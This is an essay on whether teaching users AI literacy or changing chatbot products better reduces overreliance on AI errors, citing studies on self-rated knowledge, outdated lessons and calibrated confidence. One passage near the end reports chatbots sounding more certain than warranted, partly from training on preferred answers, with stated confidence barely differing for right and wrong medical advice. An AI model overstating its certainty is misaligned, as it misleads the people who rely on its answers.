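Course organizers often measure success by asking participants how much they learned. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played a language model being trained rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for a control group. The difference may reflect real learning, but it could also reflect greater confidence. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups.

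People's ratings of their own AI knowledge are a poor substitute for a test. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which introduces a test with right and wrong answers, notes that what people think they know about AI is often unrelated or only weakly related to what they actually know. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also describe this mismatch in *How to Assess AI Literacy*. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of AI literacy measures, found limited agreement between self-ratings and tests in studies that used both. According to the review, self-ratings are still useful for measuring confidence itself. They are misleading when a school or an employer treats them as proof of competence.

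In the French study, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI had practically no correlation with their scores on the problems (0.01, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Steyvers's participants who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the model's answers on it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which ChatGPT users overestimated how well they had done, and those with more AI literacy overestimated more than novices did.

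Even an objective test can't show whether people use what they know. Most of the people Ryser and colleagues surveyed knew about hallucinations, yet 49% said their experience with hallucinations hadn't changed their trust in chatbots. Some may already have trusted chatbots about the right amount. A better test of a course would check, some weeks later, which answers people accept when nobody has told them to look for errors.

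### Lessons that expire

Specific lessons can also go out of date quickly. In Stringham's results on school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five weak spots that met the cutoff, and the newer GPT-4o had one. Anyone who switched would therefore not have needed at least four of the five lessons. A student who kept avoiding the AI for those skills would have turned down mostly right answers. An update can also make a model worse at something people have learned to trust.

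Each time a company replaced the model behind its chatbot, course designers would have to find the new model's weak spots, describe them, teach them and persuade people to stop relying on what they had learned about the old one. The software for finding and describing weak spots is still unreliable. Unlearning may be the hardest part, because a person who remembers that chatbots can't do arithmetic has no particular reason to check whether this is still true.

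General advice goes out of date more slowly, but it didn't help Puppart and Aru's students reject wrong suggestions. Lessons about the situation may be a better compromise than lessons about the model. They apply to any version of a chatbot, such as the advice to call an ambulance for crushing chest pain regardless of the chatbot's answer, or to open the airline's policy page before paying $800 for a ticket.

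### Teaching users or changing the product

In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue for teaching users what AI systems can and can't do, alongside other measures. They note that users often don't know how answers can be flawed, and that a test score of 85% means little to most people. They suggest plain summaries of how well a model can be expected to perform, which could help people choose a product or decide not to use one for a certain task. Users also know things that a provider doesn't, such as which symptoms they forgot to mention or how much money depends on the answer.

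Still, the trials give more support to those who want providers, rather than users, to do most of the work of catching errors. A two-hour workshop led to a small improvement among 76 pupils. A provider's improvements also reach people who would never take a course, and a provider can measure the model's confidence, which readers can't see even with training. Teaching users also doesn't help a job applicant, because someone else reads the output.

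Providers can make errors rarer, more visible or easier to reverse, but each approach has limits. Fewer errors are better, although the recruiters who had a better AI spent less time on the résumés. The standard disclaimer has shown little sign of helping readers find errors in medical answers. Wording that varies with the model's confidence is more promising, provided that the confidence reflects how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence using the model's internal probabilities, and they cite research showing that asking a model how sure it is works less well. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence, for example, was almost the same for right and wrong advice. The method Steyvers and colleagues used also covered only short answers with one correct solution, whereas a page of advice about a rash may contain ten claims of varying reliability.

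Providers may also have reasons not to make chatbots admit doubt often. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models may sound too sure partly because companies train them on the answers people prefer, and people prefer long, detailed ones. People might like a chatbot less if it often admitted doubt, even if that made it more useful.

Users have to do the least when errors can be reversed. If an airline honours what its chatbot promised, the customer doesn't need to have spotted the mistake before booking. Rejected job applicants don't need to know how the software ranked them if the employer lets them have their applications reviewed. But somebody has to discover the error eventually, and a delayed trip to hospital can't be undone. Keeping errors rare and warnings clear therefore matters most in healthcare, where it also makes the most sense to teach people a few symptoms that should always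 override a reassuring answer.

The case for teaching is stronger when it changes what people do before they see an AI's answer. For instance, the implicit association test seemed to make hiring choices less stereotyped without clearly helping people resist a biased AI. Similarly, a recruiter could learn to read the résumés before looking at the AI's ranking, and a patient could learn to decide in advance which symptoms need a doctor. Neither would have to find the error in a convincing answer, the skill that lessons have improved least.
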